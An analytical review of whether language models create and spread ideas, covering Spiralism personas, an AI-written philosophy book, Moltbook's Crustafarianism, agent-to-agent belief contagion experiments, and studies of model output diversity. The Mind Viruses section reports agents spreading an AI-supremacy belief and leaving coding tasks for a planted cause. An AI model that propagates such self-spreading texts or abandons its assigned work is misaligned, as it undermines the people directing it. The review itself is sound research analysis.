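In the typical case Lopez describes, someone using GPT-4o reports that a named persona has "awakened" or "emerged". The user posts a manifesto written largely by the model, and their earlier interests disappear from their account. Many users then set up a forum or website. They circulate "seeds", prompts meant to call up a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", files that store one persona so that a user can restore it later or move it to another model. Recurring themes in the texts are spirals, recursion, consciousness and the loss of memory at the end of a chat. Lopez calls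 the doctrine Spiralism and thinks the models largely invented it.

These users seem to have been sincere, whereas people could buy the Goatseus Maximus coin without believing anything. Lopez says most of them take Spiralism at least somewhat seriously and feel they are early witnesses to a new era. Spiralism comes close to the working definition of a reality-bending idea because it gives new meaning to every reply from a chatbot.

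The timing suggests that the model contributed. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, just after OpenAI updated the model on 27 March. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, although the company restored it within days. People with a taste for mysticism were presumably using ChatGPT before the surge, so their interests alone don't explain it. Some users were also upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts, which suggests that similar themes came up independently in many conversations. When Lopez tried a few of the seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, about half produced the kind of persona she was looking for.

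Lopez can't say how common the pattern is, though, because she searched for accounts that fitted it. The search may also have made the cases look more alike than they were, because a chatbot that "awakened" without mentioning spirals would have been easier to miss. Anyone who had the same conversation and dismissed it had little reason to post about it. Lopez lists heavy cannabis use, psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but without a comparison group we don't know how much more common they are among these users than among other people who post about AI on Reddit.

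The shortage of transcripts is a bigger problem for working out what the model contributed. Lopez found only a few, and in those the user had often begun with a seed found elsewhere. She also found personas that opposed Spiralism, and thought they were just mirroring their users' views. If so, the mystical personas may well be mirroring their users too. Lopez isn't sure whether the users share a coherent ideology or only similar themes.

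One commenter on her post objected that she describes the texts as if they infected people and says little about what the people believe. The commenter compared this to describing Christianity as an unusual kind of text that makes its hosts build large halls and read aloud in them. Users might spread a manifesto just because they think a sentient being wrote it and needs their help. If so, they are persuaded by the claim about who is speaking, and the rest of the doctrine could be almost anything.

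### Hypnocracy

The third case was aimed at readers of philosophy. In the winter of 2024–25, the Italian press Tlon published *Hypnocracy* as the first book by a Chinese philosopher called Jianwei Xun. *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* (Capra, 2026) recounts that the book became a bestseller, that publishers translated it into several languages, and that journalists wanted to interview Xun. In April 2025, it emerged that Xun did not exist. A group led by Andrea Colamedici, the head of Tlon, had produced the book with AI.

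The book's central concept is a form of power that multiplies competing stories, rather than suppressing the truth, until nobody has a reliable basis for judging them. It also keeps people in something like a trance by controlling their attention. A reader who accepts this idea will interpret the news in general differently, including a presidential announcement, a viral video and a denial of either. Of the four cases, this one has the most intellectual content.

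Colamedici used language models both to generate concepts and to criticise them, whereas Ayrey had to supply the criticism himself. A model that can find weak points in its own suggestions and improve them contributes more than raw material. But somebody still had to decide which criticisms were right and when a concept was finished. Only a full record of the exchanges could show whether the central idea came from a model, from Colamedici, or from their conversation in a way that cannot be clearly credited to either.

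Capra complains that the book promotes critical awareness but was written without any. That seems unfair, since by Capra's own account Colamedici planned the whole thing to demonstrate the book's thesis that narratives and authors have become unreliable. But the planning weakens the case as evidence that models can originate belief systems, because the demonstration was Colamedici's idea. The invented author's mysterious absence probably also helped to sell copies. The case shows that a book made with AI can pass as serious philosophy for several months, but not what a model would have written without an experienced publisher in charge.

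### Crustafarianism on Moltbook

The fourth case seemed to remove people from the process. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives a language model persistent files, including one that describes the agent's personality, and runs it at intervals so it can act without a new request.

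Within two days, an account had announced the Church of Molt, offered 63 seats for prophets and called its members Crustafarians. The religion used imagery of claws and moulting. Agents on the site also debated their own consciousness, published a manifesto for a republic and appeared to invent a secret language. Screenshots spread quickly, and some people took them as signs that machines were forming a society.

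*Best Of Moltbook*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that OpenClaw began as a lobster-themed assistant called Clawdbot and then became Moltbot. It also points out that Reddit is a major source of training data, so models should be unusually good at imitating its users. An agent asked to be creative on a site called Moltbook therefore already had a theme and a style to work with, which makes the lobsters less mysterious. Moulting is still quite a good metaphor for an agent that loses its memory between sessions.

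The essay gives some evidence that agents could have done this on their own. Its author asked an agent to take part, and the agent's comments were much like everyone else's. One user claimed that their agent had started the Crustafarian forum "while I slept". Nobody has verified this, and even if it's true, we wouldn't know what instructions the user had left. The essay suggests that owners' prompts ranged from telling an agent to post whatever it liked to supplying the exact words, and warns that a person might be behind any particularly interesting post.

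### Telling the agents from their owners

This problem of attribution is the main objection to all four cases. If a person chose the subject, wrote the prompt, discarded the dull results and publicised the rest, the idea's success may show only that the person has good taste. Moltbook is the only case in which a researcher has used data to try to separate the person's contribution from the model's.

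*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society with no human users involved. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, and journalists who found that a security flaw let people post directly under any agent's name.

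To identify human involvement, Li looked at timing. OpenClaw wakes an agent on a schedule, which for Moltbook meant every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person will prompt an agent whenever they happen to think of something. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

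An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. An agent with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours between posts also averages four hours, but scores about 1.2. Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence.

The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents over two weeks. Only 9,838 agents had made the five posts needed for a score. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between.

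Moltbook's security breach then allowed Li to test the method. The site went offline and reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents when it reopened on 3 February. Li reasoned that owners actively directing their agents would notice and return first. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Crustafarian content fell from 0.51% of posts before the breach to 0.18% after the restart, as one would expect if people had been keeping it going. In an earlier version of the study, Li classed the account behind the founding post as very irregular, with a score above 2.

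The test has several problems. The 36.9% figure matches the earlier version of the study, which used less data and a different rule for which posts and accounts to include. The equivalent figure in the newer version is 54.8%, which reduces the gap from 51 percentage points to 33. Li also reports that the share of autonomous accounts jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents not needing manual reconnection. That contradicts the test's assumption that every agent needed it. The length of the outage is also unclear. Li puts it at 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. A shutdown on 1 February, which Li gives elsewhere as the date, would fit the shorter figure.

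The outage could also have made autonomous agents look human. For example, an agent might post five times at exact four-hour intervals, go silent for 68 hours because the site is down, and then post five more times on the same schedule. Its coefficient of variation would be about 1.8, well into the range that Li attributes to people. Unless Li removed the outage before calculating the scores, any agent that posted before and after it would tend to look irregular. Such agents may have been especially common among the first to return, in which case the outage itself would partly produce the test's result.

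Li stresses that none of six famous topics on Moltbook, including Crustafarianism, began with a clearly autonomous account. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because only four of the six originating accounts could be scored. Four accounts drawn at random from a population in which 15.3% were autonomous would include no autonomous accounts about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

The timing of posts is an imperfect guide to who came up with their content. An owner could write a religion into an agent's personality file and let it preach on a regular schedule, or wake an agent at odd hours and tell it to post about anything it liked. In the newer data, timing had no significant relationship with either the promotional content of the posts or the type of owner. Crustafarian posts might also have fallen because interest in the joke had faded.

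People probably contributed heavily to Moltbook's most famous posts, given how many agents each person controlled and how easy it was to post in an agent's name. But neither Li's data nor the claim about the sleeping owner can establish whether a person or an agent wrote the announcement of the Church of Molt. Crustafarianism also doesn't seem to have spread much among the agents. Even before the breach, it appeared in about one post in 200, and about nine-tenths of the content on the six topics was new posts rather than replies. It reached a far larger audience when people shared screenshots.

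### Human religions had editors too

A good reply to the objection about attribution is that people also select and edit human religions. Early Christians wrote many more gospels than the four in the New Testament, and generations of scribes, preachers and translators shaped how believers understood those four. If those gospels still count as the work of their authors, then the Goatse Gospels can count as the work of a model even though Ayrey picked them out.

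The reply works against anyone who thinks that human involvement makes the model's contribution worthless, but it leaves open how much the model contributed. In the history of Christianity, the writers and editors were all human, so we can credit people with the ability to found a religion without deciding how much each group did. When a person edits a model's writing, we need to know how much each did to judge the model's ability. If selection accounts for most of a religion's success, then a model that writes 9,000 scriptures for a person to sort through has shown much less ability than a model that writes a single good one.

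The reply therefore supports a claim about people and models working together, which is already worrying in some cases. A cult leader who wants new scripture could use the result whether the model or the human editor contributed more. To learn about the model's own ability, researchers would need to keep the human contribution the same and change the source of the text. For example, they could give the same editors unlabeled doctrines, some written by models and some by people, and see which ones the editors choose and which ones readers later adopt. They could also remove the human editor altogether.

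### Introducing an idea and counting who adopts it

A proposal from September 2026 describes a way to study ideas without human editors. Researchers would set up groups of agents in realistic settings, such as running a business, reviewing research or posting on a copy of a social network. During an otherwise normal run, one or more agents would introduce an idea, a phrase or a political position, and the researchers would track how far it spread. If false or antisocial ideas spread well, that would be a reason not to release the model. The spread of true and helpful ideas would be less worrying, though even a good idea can become dogma.

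Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had already run a similar test in *Mind Viruses*, with researchers from Anthropic, its fellows programme and the Swiss university EPFL. They put six agents to work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a belief to spread by private message: that people should protect whales, that AI systems deserve moral consideration, that one country should dominate the world, or that AI should rule over humans. At the end, each agent wrote notes for its future self, which an LLM judge scored from 0 to 3. An agent counted as a convert only if its notes scored 3.

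The harmless beliefs spread among agents built on most of the models tested. In one run, agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 left their coding tasks and began designing software to translate whale calls. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents built on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those built on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

Papadopoulos and colleagues chose the topics, and models wrote the messages. The researchers had one model, Kimi K2.5, write variations on a set of starting prompts. They tested how well each variation spread and gave the scores back to Kimi for another round. Automatic scoring replaced much of the selection that Ayrey had done by eye. This is the clearest evidence that a model can write a doctrine that spreads without a person picking out the good passages, at least when it spreads among other models and someone has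 set up the competition.

A second experiment tested whether a belief could survive a long chain of conversations. An agent with the belief talked to several new agents, one at a time. The researchers then wiped the conversations, leaving only the agents' files, and introduced each convert to more new agents. They repeated this up to ten times.

The share of conversations that produce a convert is an estimate of p, the chance that a convert passes the belief on in one meeting. If each convert meets k new agents, it produces p × k further converts on average. The belief grows if p × k is more than 1, which means k must be more than 1/p.

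A variant of the experiment, which spread instructions to act rather than beliefs, provides some realistic values for p. Agents that had copied the text into their personality file passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that had saved it in another file did so in only 17%, mostly because they didn't mention it to the next agent. The table shows what those rates would imply, starting with one convert.

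| Chance of passing it on (p) | New agents each convert meets (k) | New converts per convert (p × k) | New converts in the fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2 | 1.10 | 1.6 |
| 55% | 4 | 2.20 | 51.5 |
| 17% | 4 | 0.68 | 0.1 |

Where an agent saves a text can therefore determine whether an idea spreads through a network or dies out. The calculation assumes that every agent a convert meets is new to the idea, so real growth would slow as fewer such agents remained.

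The count also depends on what we mean by "the same idea". In some chains, the message kept spreading just as well after its original content had disappeared. A doctrine of American dominance turned into a concern for the stability of the computers that the agents were running on. A call for AI rights lost its position on rights and became a practice of treating the next agent as real. Some versions survived better because they told each agent to copy the text word for word. All these cases would look like successes if only converts were counted, so Papadopoulos and colleagues separately asked the agents about the original belief.

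Another complication is that agents can come up with the same idea independently. The messages in these experiments were full of resonance, consciousness, mirrors and survival after memory loss, much like the texts that Lopez collected. To check whether competition had favoured these themes, the researchers asked Kimi for new messages that hadn't been through any selection. Themes of consciousness and persistence appeared in 96% of the new messages and 99% of those that had succeeded in the competition. Kimi evidently tended to write this way before any selection, as did most of the other models they tried. Removing the themes made the messages somewhat less effective on average, though, especially the harmful ones.

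This may explain why users of spiral personas kept finding what they thought were their own insights in other people's posts. It also means a test of whether an idea spreads needs a control group of agents that are never exposed to it, to show how many would have expressed it anyway.

So far, these ideas have been fairly easy to stop. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's personality file made the agent almost completely immune, and warned agents sometimes talked the other agent out of the idea. Agents with work to do passed ideas on less often than idle ones. The researchers also built a copy of Moltbook, where their usual method failed to produce a message that spread through public posts, partly because other posts diluted it. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to spread such messages, but none was very successful. If messages bred to spread do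 badly on a busy forum, it's less surprising that Crustafarianism spread little among the agents there.

Papadopoulos and colleagues compared harmless beliefs with harmful ones, but this doesn't compare true ideas with false ones, since a belief such as love of whales is neither. Other researchers have introduced falsehoods. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes agents that spread fabricated claims through messages and simulated web articles, and *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes debates in which one agent has received misleading information. A fair comparison of true and false ideas would need true claims spread under the same conditions.

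Suppose that agents adopt a true claim in 40 of 100 meetings and a false one in 30. If each convert meets three new agents, the true claim produces 1.2 converts per convert and the false one 0.9. After ten rounds, the true claim would be gaining about six new converts per round and the false one would have almost died out. A modest difference in adoption per meeting can therefore decide whether a claim spreads through a network. But with only 100 meetings per claim, this gap could easily be due to chance, so the test would need several hundred meetings for each.

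The harder part of such a test is choosing the claims. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026), whether an agent adopted a belief depended on how plausible the claim was, how reliable its source seemed, the agent's persona and what the agent already believed. Agents might therefore adopt a plausible false claim more readily than a surprising true one. If the true claims in a test were also the more plausible ones, a good result would show only that agents accept plausible claims. Most well-known facts also appear in models' training data, which gives true claims an unfair advantage. Researchers can avoid this by using a simulated world, such as an invented economy where they decide whether a supplier has gone bankrupt and no agent can know the answer in advance.

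The same study found that a belief was harder to remove from a population of agents than to prevent. A test that stops once a false claim has spread would miss this. Researchers could continue the run, introduce a correction in the same way as the original claim, and count how many agents abandon the claim.

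## The view that model output is fluent but conventional

People who hold the third view accept that a single story, slogan or doctrine from a language model can be well written and look original. But they claim that the same few ideas keep turning up across many outputs, whether from one model or several. They would expect Kimi K2.5 to keep returning to consciousness and persistence, as it did when Papadopoulos and colleagues asked it for messages that might spread among other agents.

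*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o to name a dappled-gray filly living in the mountains. Five of its answers were Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. Eight people gave eight different names, including Oolong, Teazle and Greg. Silvermist is arguably a better name for a horse than Greg, so a judge who saw one answer at a time might well prefer the model's.

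### Measuring the variety of a set

The most common measure is average pairwise similarity. A program called an embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Cosine similarity then compares two lists, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results, and |a| is the length of the arrow that list a represents. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common. For a set of n texts, researchers average the scores of all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

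NoveltyBench counts distinct ideas. Zhang and colleagues asked each model the same question ten times and used a small classifier to group the answers. Two answers belong in the same group if someone who has read one would gain nothing from the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as a repeat. The paper gives the classifier's agreement with human labels as 79% in one place and 71% in another, so the counts are approximate.

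The benchmark also combines variety with quality. It assumes that a user who has seen one answer will ask for another with probability p, which the researchers set at 0.8, and that repeats are worthless:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × uᵢ

The sum covers only answers that aren't repeats, uᵢ is the i-th answer's quality score out of 10, and k is the number of answers.

Suppose a model writes ten stories about loneliness, and each scores 9 out of 10. Eight are about a lighthouse keeper who finds a letter. The fourth and one later story are about a retired baker who keeps laying an extra place at the table. If two stories have a similarity of 0.9 when they share a plot and 0.7 when they don't, this set compares with one with ten different plots as follows.

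| Measure | Two plots | Ten plots |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality of each story | 9 | 9 |
| Average pairwise similarity | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Distinct ideas | 2 | 10 |
| Utility | 3.0 | 9 |

Anyone who graded the stories one at a time would see no difference between the sets. Average similarity also changes less than one might expect, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what score a varied set would get.

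### How alike the models are

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real ChatGPT conversations and collected 50 answers per model to each. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The answers to a request for a metaphor about time seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

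In NoveltyBench, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 distinct answers in ten attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones from the same family. The most varied model, the small Llama 3.2 1B, averaged 6.7 distinct answers, but its utility score was lower than GPT-4o's, so many of those answers must have been poor.

These models are now old, but newer ones don't seem to give more varied answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on twelve topics. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the earlier result.

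Schaeffer and colleagues argue, however, that Jiang and colleagues made this similarity look more alarming than it is. The original study's baseline was the similarity between answers to different requests, which is typically about 0.11. But a blurb for a new religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air had twice as much oxygen will differ no matter who writes them. A fairer baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8.

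In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. So the models repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested.

The re-analysis also found one dominant metaphor for time rather than two. A river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' answers and in 90.2% of the older answers that Jiang and colleagues shared, while weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the older ones. Using the same metaphor in nine answers out of ten is less varied than splitting evenly between two, so the correction hardly makes the models look better. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics, though, so these figures overstate how repetitive models are in general.

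### Whether people are more varied

A river is also an old human metaphor for time, going back to Heraclitus. People repeat one another too, and Jiang and colleagues collected no human answers, so their study can't show that models are less varied than people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but didn't use them because they suspected that most were machine-written.

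Studies that include people mostly support the view that model output is conventional. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares 23 models with human annotators in several languages. In 245 of the 253 pairs of models, the two models' answers were more alike than different people's answers were. The eight exceptions all involved very small models that became incoherent outside English. In NoveltyBench, the human answers came from eight of the researchers, all from the same institution, yet their answers were more varied than those of most models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that found the same pattern on standard creativity tests, even after controlling for how the answers were structured. If chatbots wrote some of the "human" answers in such studies, the true gap is probably larger.

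The most detailed comparison comes from a metaphor experiment in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026), a preprint that has not had peer review. Dong and Yakura recruited 318 native and 326 non-native English speakers. Each person wrote four metaphors, about a boring class, disgusting food, a terrible film or show, and a messy room, in the form "It feels like… This is because…".

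The researchers assigned the writers to three groups. One group worked alone. Another saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing and could adopt or change them. The third wrote their own metaphors, then saw five suggested explanations. The researchers measured each metaphor's similarity to the average of all the others on the same topic in the same group. They used a different embedding model from the one in *Artificial Hivemind*, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.

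| Help from GPT-4o | Similarity, native speakers | Similarity, non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| Metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |

People who saw the model's metaphors produced a narrower range of metaphors, while people who got help only with explanations kept nearly all their variety. But when Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the measurement, the second group's texts were also more alike. The model's help had apparently shifted their wording towards a common style without changing their ideas.

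A separate panel of 351 people then rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 for novelty, surprise, fit and quality of explanation, without knowing who had used AI. Seeing the model's metaphors raised native speakers' scores by 4.8 points for novelty and surprise combined, and by 3.1 for fit and explanation. Non-native speakers gained 3.7 points on fit and explanation but had no clear gain in novelty. So the individual metaphors improved while the set became less varied. Doshi and Hauser reported much the same pattern in 2024, in a paper that helped start this line of research.

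Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the human writers with models. They built a persona from each participant's age, education, native language and other details, and had three models write metaphors as those personas. Every simulated set was less varied than every human one. The most varied simulated set, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, had a similarity score 0.10 higher than the set from people who had seen GPT-4o's metaphors, and GPT-4o mini's was 0.24 higher.

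They call this gap a structural constraint that better prompting might not close. A test of three models writing one-line metaphors is too narrow to establish that, especially when the gap was more than twice as large for one model as for another. The panel also rated only the human writers' metaphors, so the experiment doesn't show whether these were better than the simulated ones.

### Advertisements and invented words

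Two other studies look at what kind of ideas models fall back on. In *Galton's Law of Mediocrity*, Keon, Karim and colleagues (2025) took 1,045 advertising concepts from their own database. They asked six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to shorten each concept by about 35%, 70% and 95%, without saying what to cut. One advert for car sensors featured "tree people" who suddenly moved. At 35%, the tree people remained in less detail. At 70% they were fading, and the 95% version kept only the message that the sensors detect what a driver can't see.

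In a sample of 25 adverts, emotional cues and metaphors fell most, by more than 60% between the mildest and most severe cuts. Visual details fell by 56%, and brand references and slogans by 30–40%. This part of the study is weak evidence of conventionality, because a person told to cut an advert by 95% would probably also keep the product and drop details such as the tree people. The researchers didn't ask any people to do the task.

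In the second half of the study, Keon and colleagues gave the models the shortest versions and asked them to build full adverts again. The new adverts used more varied vocabulary than the originals, and almost every four-word sequence was new. Yet phrases such as "whisper secrets", "endless possibilities" and "crafted sanctuary" recurred in adverts for very different products. In a sample of 100, 71% of the newly added ideas were metaphors. When the researchers supplied three or four creative details from the original, the models produced a better balance of metaphor, emotion, imagery and slogans, but they still used familiar phrases.

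The rebuilt adverts also had little in common with the originals, scoring 0.22 to 0.29 for similarity. Keon and colleagues interpret this as lost creativity, but a very creative new advert for the same car could score just as low. The recurring phrases are better evidence, though it would help to know how often human copywriters use them.

*Making Sense of "Cozy Chaos"* (Dinu, Florescu and Resceanu, International Conference on Computational Creativity, 2026) compared 24 models with 24 students on eight tasks that involved inventing words and expressions. In earlier work, the team had scored the same 2,304 answers automatically, and the models had scored slightly higher. The 2026 paper examined style and found that the models used longer words and a more positive tone, while the students used much more negation. Given the phrase "a sea of", one model offered "endless serenity" and one student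 offered "unsolicited advice from that aunt".

The models also followed the rules of word formation more closely than the students did. When asked to form words with "-ish", the models added it to ordinary bases, as in "chirpish", whereas the students produced "scrollish" and "bottleish". Dinu and colleagues connect this to Boden's distinction between exploring a set of rules and transforming it. It seems an overstatement to say that a word like "bottleish" transforms the rules, and some of the rule-breaking may have been accidental, since the students were non-native speakers.

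The study compares the average style of two groups and doesn't count how many different ideas each produced. It suggests that the models share a style, since a program that analysed writing style separated them from the students, with the exception of two students and ChatGPT. A classifier that had to identify the writer of a single answer was right only 75% of the time, so a single answer often reveals little about who wrote it.

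### Pooled preferences and the benchmarks that miss them

The usual explanation for this sameness is preference training, which rewards a model for answers that a pool of raters likes. The essayist Gwern makes this argument in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, complaining that "preference learning" rarely learns anyone's preferences because it predicts what will be popular with raters as a whole. A system that learns only the majority's choice will write the same kind of story for everyone, instead of matching individual tastes with tidy stories for some readers and strange ones for others.

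Jiang and colleagues provide some support for the view that preference training makes output less varied. They had 25 people judge each answer or pair of answers, and the judges often disagreed. Automated scorers, including the reward models that developers use in training, matched people's ratings less well when people considered the answers about equally good. If a scorer prefers one of several equally good answers, training will make the others rarer. But part of this result is to be expected, because any imperfect scorer will correlate less well with people when the answers are close in quality. Preference training may also not be the main cause of the reduced variety, since studies differ on which stage of training is responsible.

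Gwern also argues that benchmarks can't detect the problem if they score each output in isolation, because ten copies of a good story get the same average score as ten different good stories. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences and found that over 90% evaluated a single or best answer. A developer could therefore make a model more repetitive without lowering its score on these benchmarks.

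He proposes a long list of tests that would penalise repetition, including these:

| Test | What the model does | What earns a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Free association | Keeps giving the next word that comes to mind | Using few different words or soon repeating one |
| Telephone game | Expands a summary into a story, summarises the story, then expands the new summary | Producing the same story twice in a row after only a few rounds |
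| Quilting | Chooses from a shuffled pile of fragments and writes a story around them | Choosing the same fragments every time |
| Shaggy dog contest | Writes stories with no point, which other models then try to interpret | Stories in which the other models find similar morals |
| Fermi problems | Estimates an obscure quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in Chicago, in many ways | Using similar methods each time |

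These tests are proposals without results, and some would be easy to cheat. A model that produced gibberish would do well at free association and might never repeat itself in the telephone game. In the Fermi test, Gwern would guard against this by discarding any answer that was wrong by more than a factor of 100. He wants all the tests to run automatically, partly because human raters increasingly use AI. Many of the tests therefore depend on embeddings or LLM judges, which have their own faults.

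### Recovering variety

The conventional-output view would be much weaker if a better prompt could make models' answers more varied. Zhang and colleagues found that paraphrasing the request, or telling the model to strive for unique answers, made little difference. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one worked far better, and made Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro about as varied as the human group.

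This shows that models can produce less obvious ideas but don't do so by default. However, the method only works within a conversation, so if a million people each ask once for a horse's name, many will still get Silvermist.

A developer could instead add an instruction to every user's request. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings, and the most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. It more than tripled one measure of the answers' variety. Among the answers that could be labelled, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the model that labelled the ideas couldn't classify around 40% of the new answers, compared with 20% before. The rewording clearly made the language more varied, but its effect on the ideas is uncertain, and nobody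 checked whether the metaphors were good.

*On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that asking for diversity helps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best closed model under that prompt, still averaged only 0.49 on the study's measure of variety, though the score is hard to interpret without knowing what people would get.

Changing how a model picks its tokens has been less successful. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely tokens according to how confident the model is. The 61% of pairs with similarity above 0.8 came from this test. They concluded that developers also need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody had shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. In Dong and Yakura's simulations, raising the temperature made the metaphors more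 varied up to a point, but only GPT-4o mini got past that point, and about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

Gwern describes a more hands-on method in *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025). He asks a model to suggest edits to a piece of writing, treats the suggestions as examples of what to avoid, and has the model work out why they were bad before it tries again. He finds the method particularly useful for fiction, but his evidence is his own experience, not a controlled test.

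### When one good idea is enough

Many people who ask a model for an idea need only one. Someone who wants a joke for a wedding speech won't mind if a stranger gets the same joke. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't show how much variety users want, and that a consistent answer may be better for a question such as which car to buy. When they scored only the first answer, larger models did better than smaller ones. The ratings in the metaphor experiment also suggest that a typical writer benefits from a model's ideas, even if those ideas are conventional.

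This reply works less well for someone who wants an exceptional idea. Gwern gets good results by having a model generate many candidates, rank them and select the best, but this method depends on the candidates being different. If each distinct idea has a 10% chance of being excellent, ten distinct ideas give a 65% chance of at least one excellent idea (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If the ten candidates contain only two distinct ideas, the chance falls to 19%.

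The metaphor experiment gives some evidence that seeing GPT-4o's metaphors helps less near the top of the score range. Native speakers' novelty and surprise scores rose by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 near the top. Non-native speakers' scores rose only near the bottom. Dong and Yakura say that the most creative metaphors gained little or nothing, which understates the gain for native speakers.

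Some ideas are also valuable because other people don't have them. If every competitor is asking the same model, an advertiser who needs only one slogan still has reason to care how varied the model's slogans are.

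## Whether novelty can be measured apart from good writing

A set of slogans can be varied without any of them being new, so an advertiser who wants an original slogan also needs to judge each one individually. Whether a formula, a person or an LLM judge gives the score, it should depend on the idea. If wording the same idea more gracefully or adding detail raises the score, then the score partly measures the writing. The score should also be close to zero for a sentence with no idea in it.

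### Three formulas and a meaningless sentence

The simplest formula counts unfamiliar phrases. An n-gram is a run of n words, and n-gram novelty is the proportion of a text's n-grams that don't appear in a large reference corpus:

n-gram novelty = n-grams absent from the corpus / all n-grams in the text

Average surprisal measures how improbable each token was, given the text before it. For a text of T tokens, the formula is:

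average surprisal = −(1/T) × Σ log₂ P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Average surprisal is in bits, but researchers usually report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 16 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

The third formula compares meanings instead of words, using embeddings and cosine similarity as the measures of variety do. If φ(y) is the embedding of a text y, the score is the distance from y to its nearest neighbour among the texts d in the corpus C:

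semantic novelty = min over all d in C of [1 − cosine similarity(φ(y), φ(d))]

None of these formulas measures whether a text makes sense. The advice "Doctors should wash their hands before they deliver a baby" would have surprised most doctors in the 1840s. Swapping the verbs gives "Doctors should deliver their hands before they wash a baby", which has the same ten words but is nonsense. The table uses invented figures to show how the two sentences might score against a library of the period.

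| Measure | Good advice | Verbs swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Three-word phrases absent from the library | 2 of 8 (25%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Average surprisal | 4 bits | 6 bits |
| Perplexity | 16 | 64 |
| Distance from the nearest text | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The nonsense scores higher on every measure, though the gap in semantic distance would probably be small, because both sentences are about doctors, hands and babies and would be close to the same midwifery manuals. That closeness also lowers the good advice's score. Many books discussed washing or childbirth, so the formula gives little credit for connecting the two.

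In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two such formulas and an LLM judge on texts they had already sorted into more and less creative. The texts were 300 plot summaries (half by people, half by models), solutions to household problems, and the introductions to 1,026 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Their phrase-counting measure, the Creativity Index, is roughly the share of words that fall in phrases not found on the web, averaged over several phrase lengths. The table gives the average for the more creative texts first.

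| Texts compared | Creativity Index | Perplexity | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plots by people / by models | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 2.69 / 2.02 |
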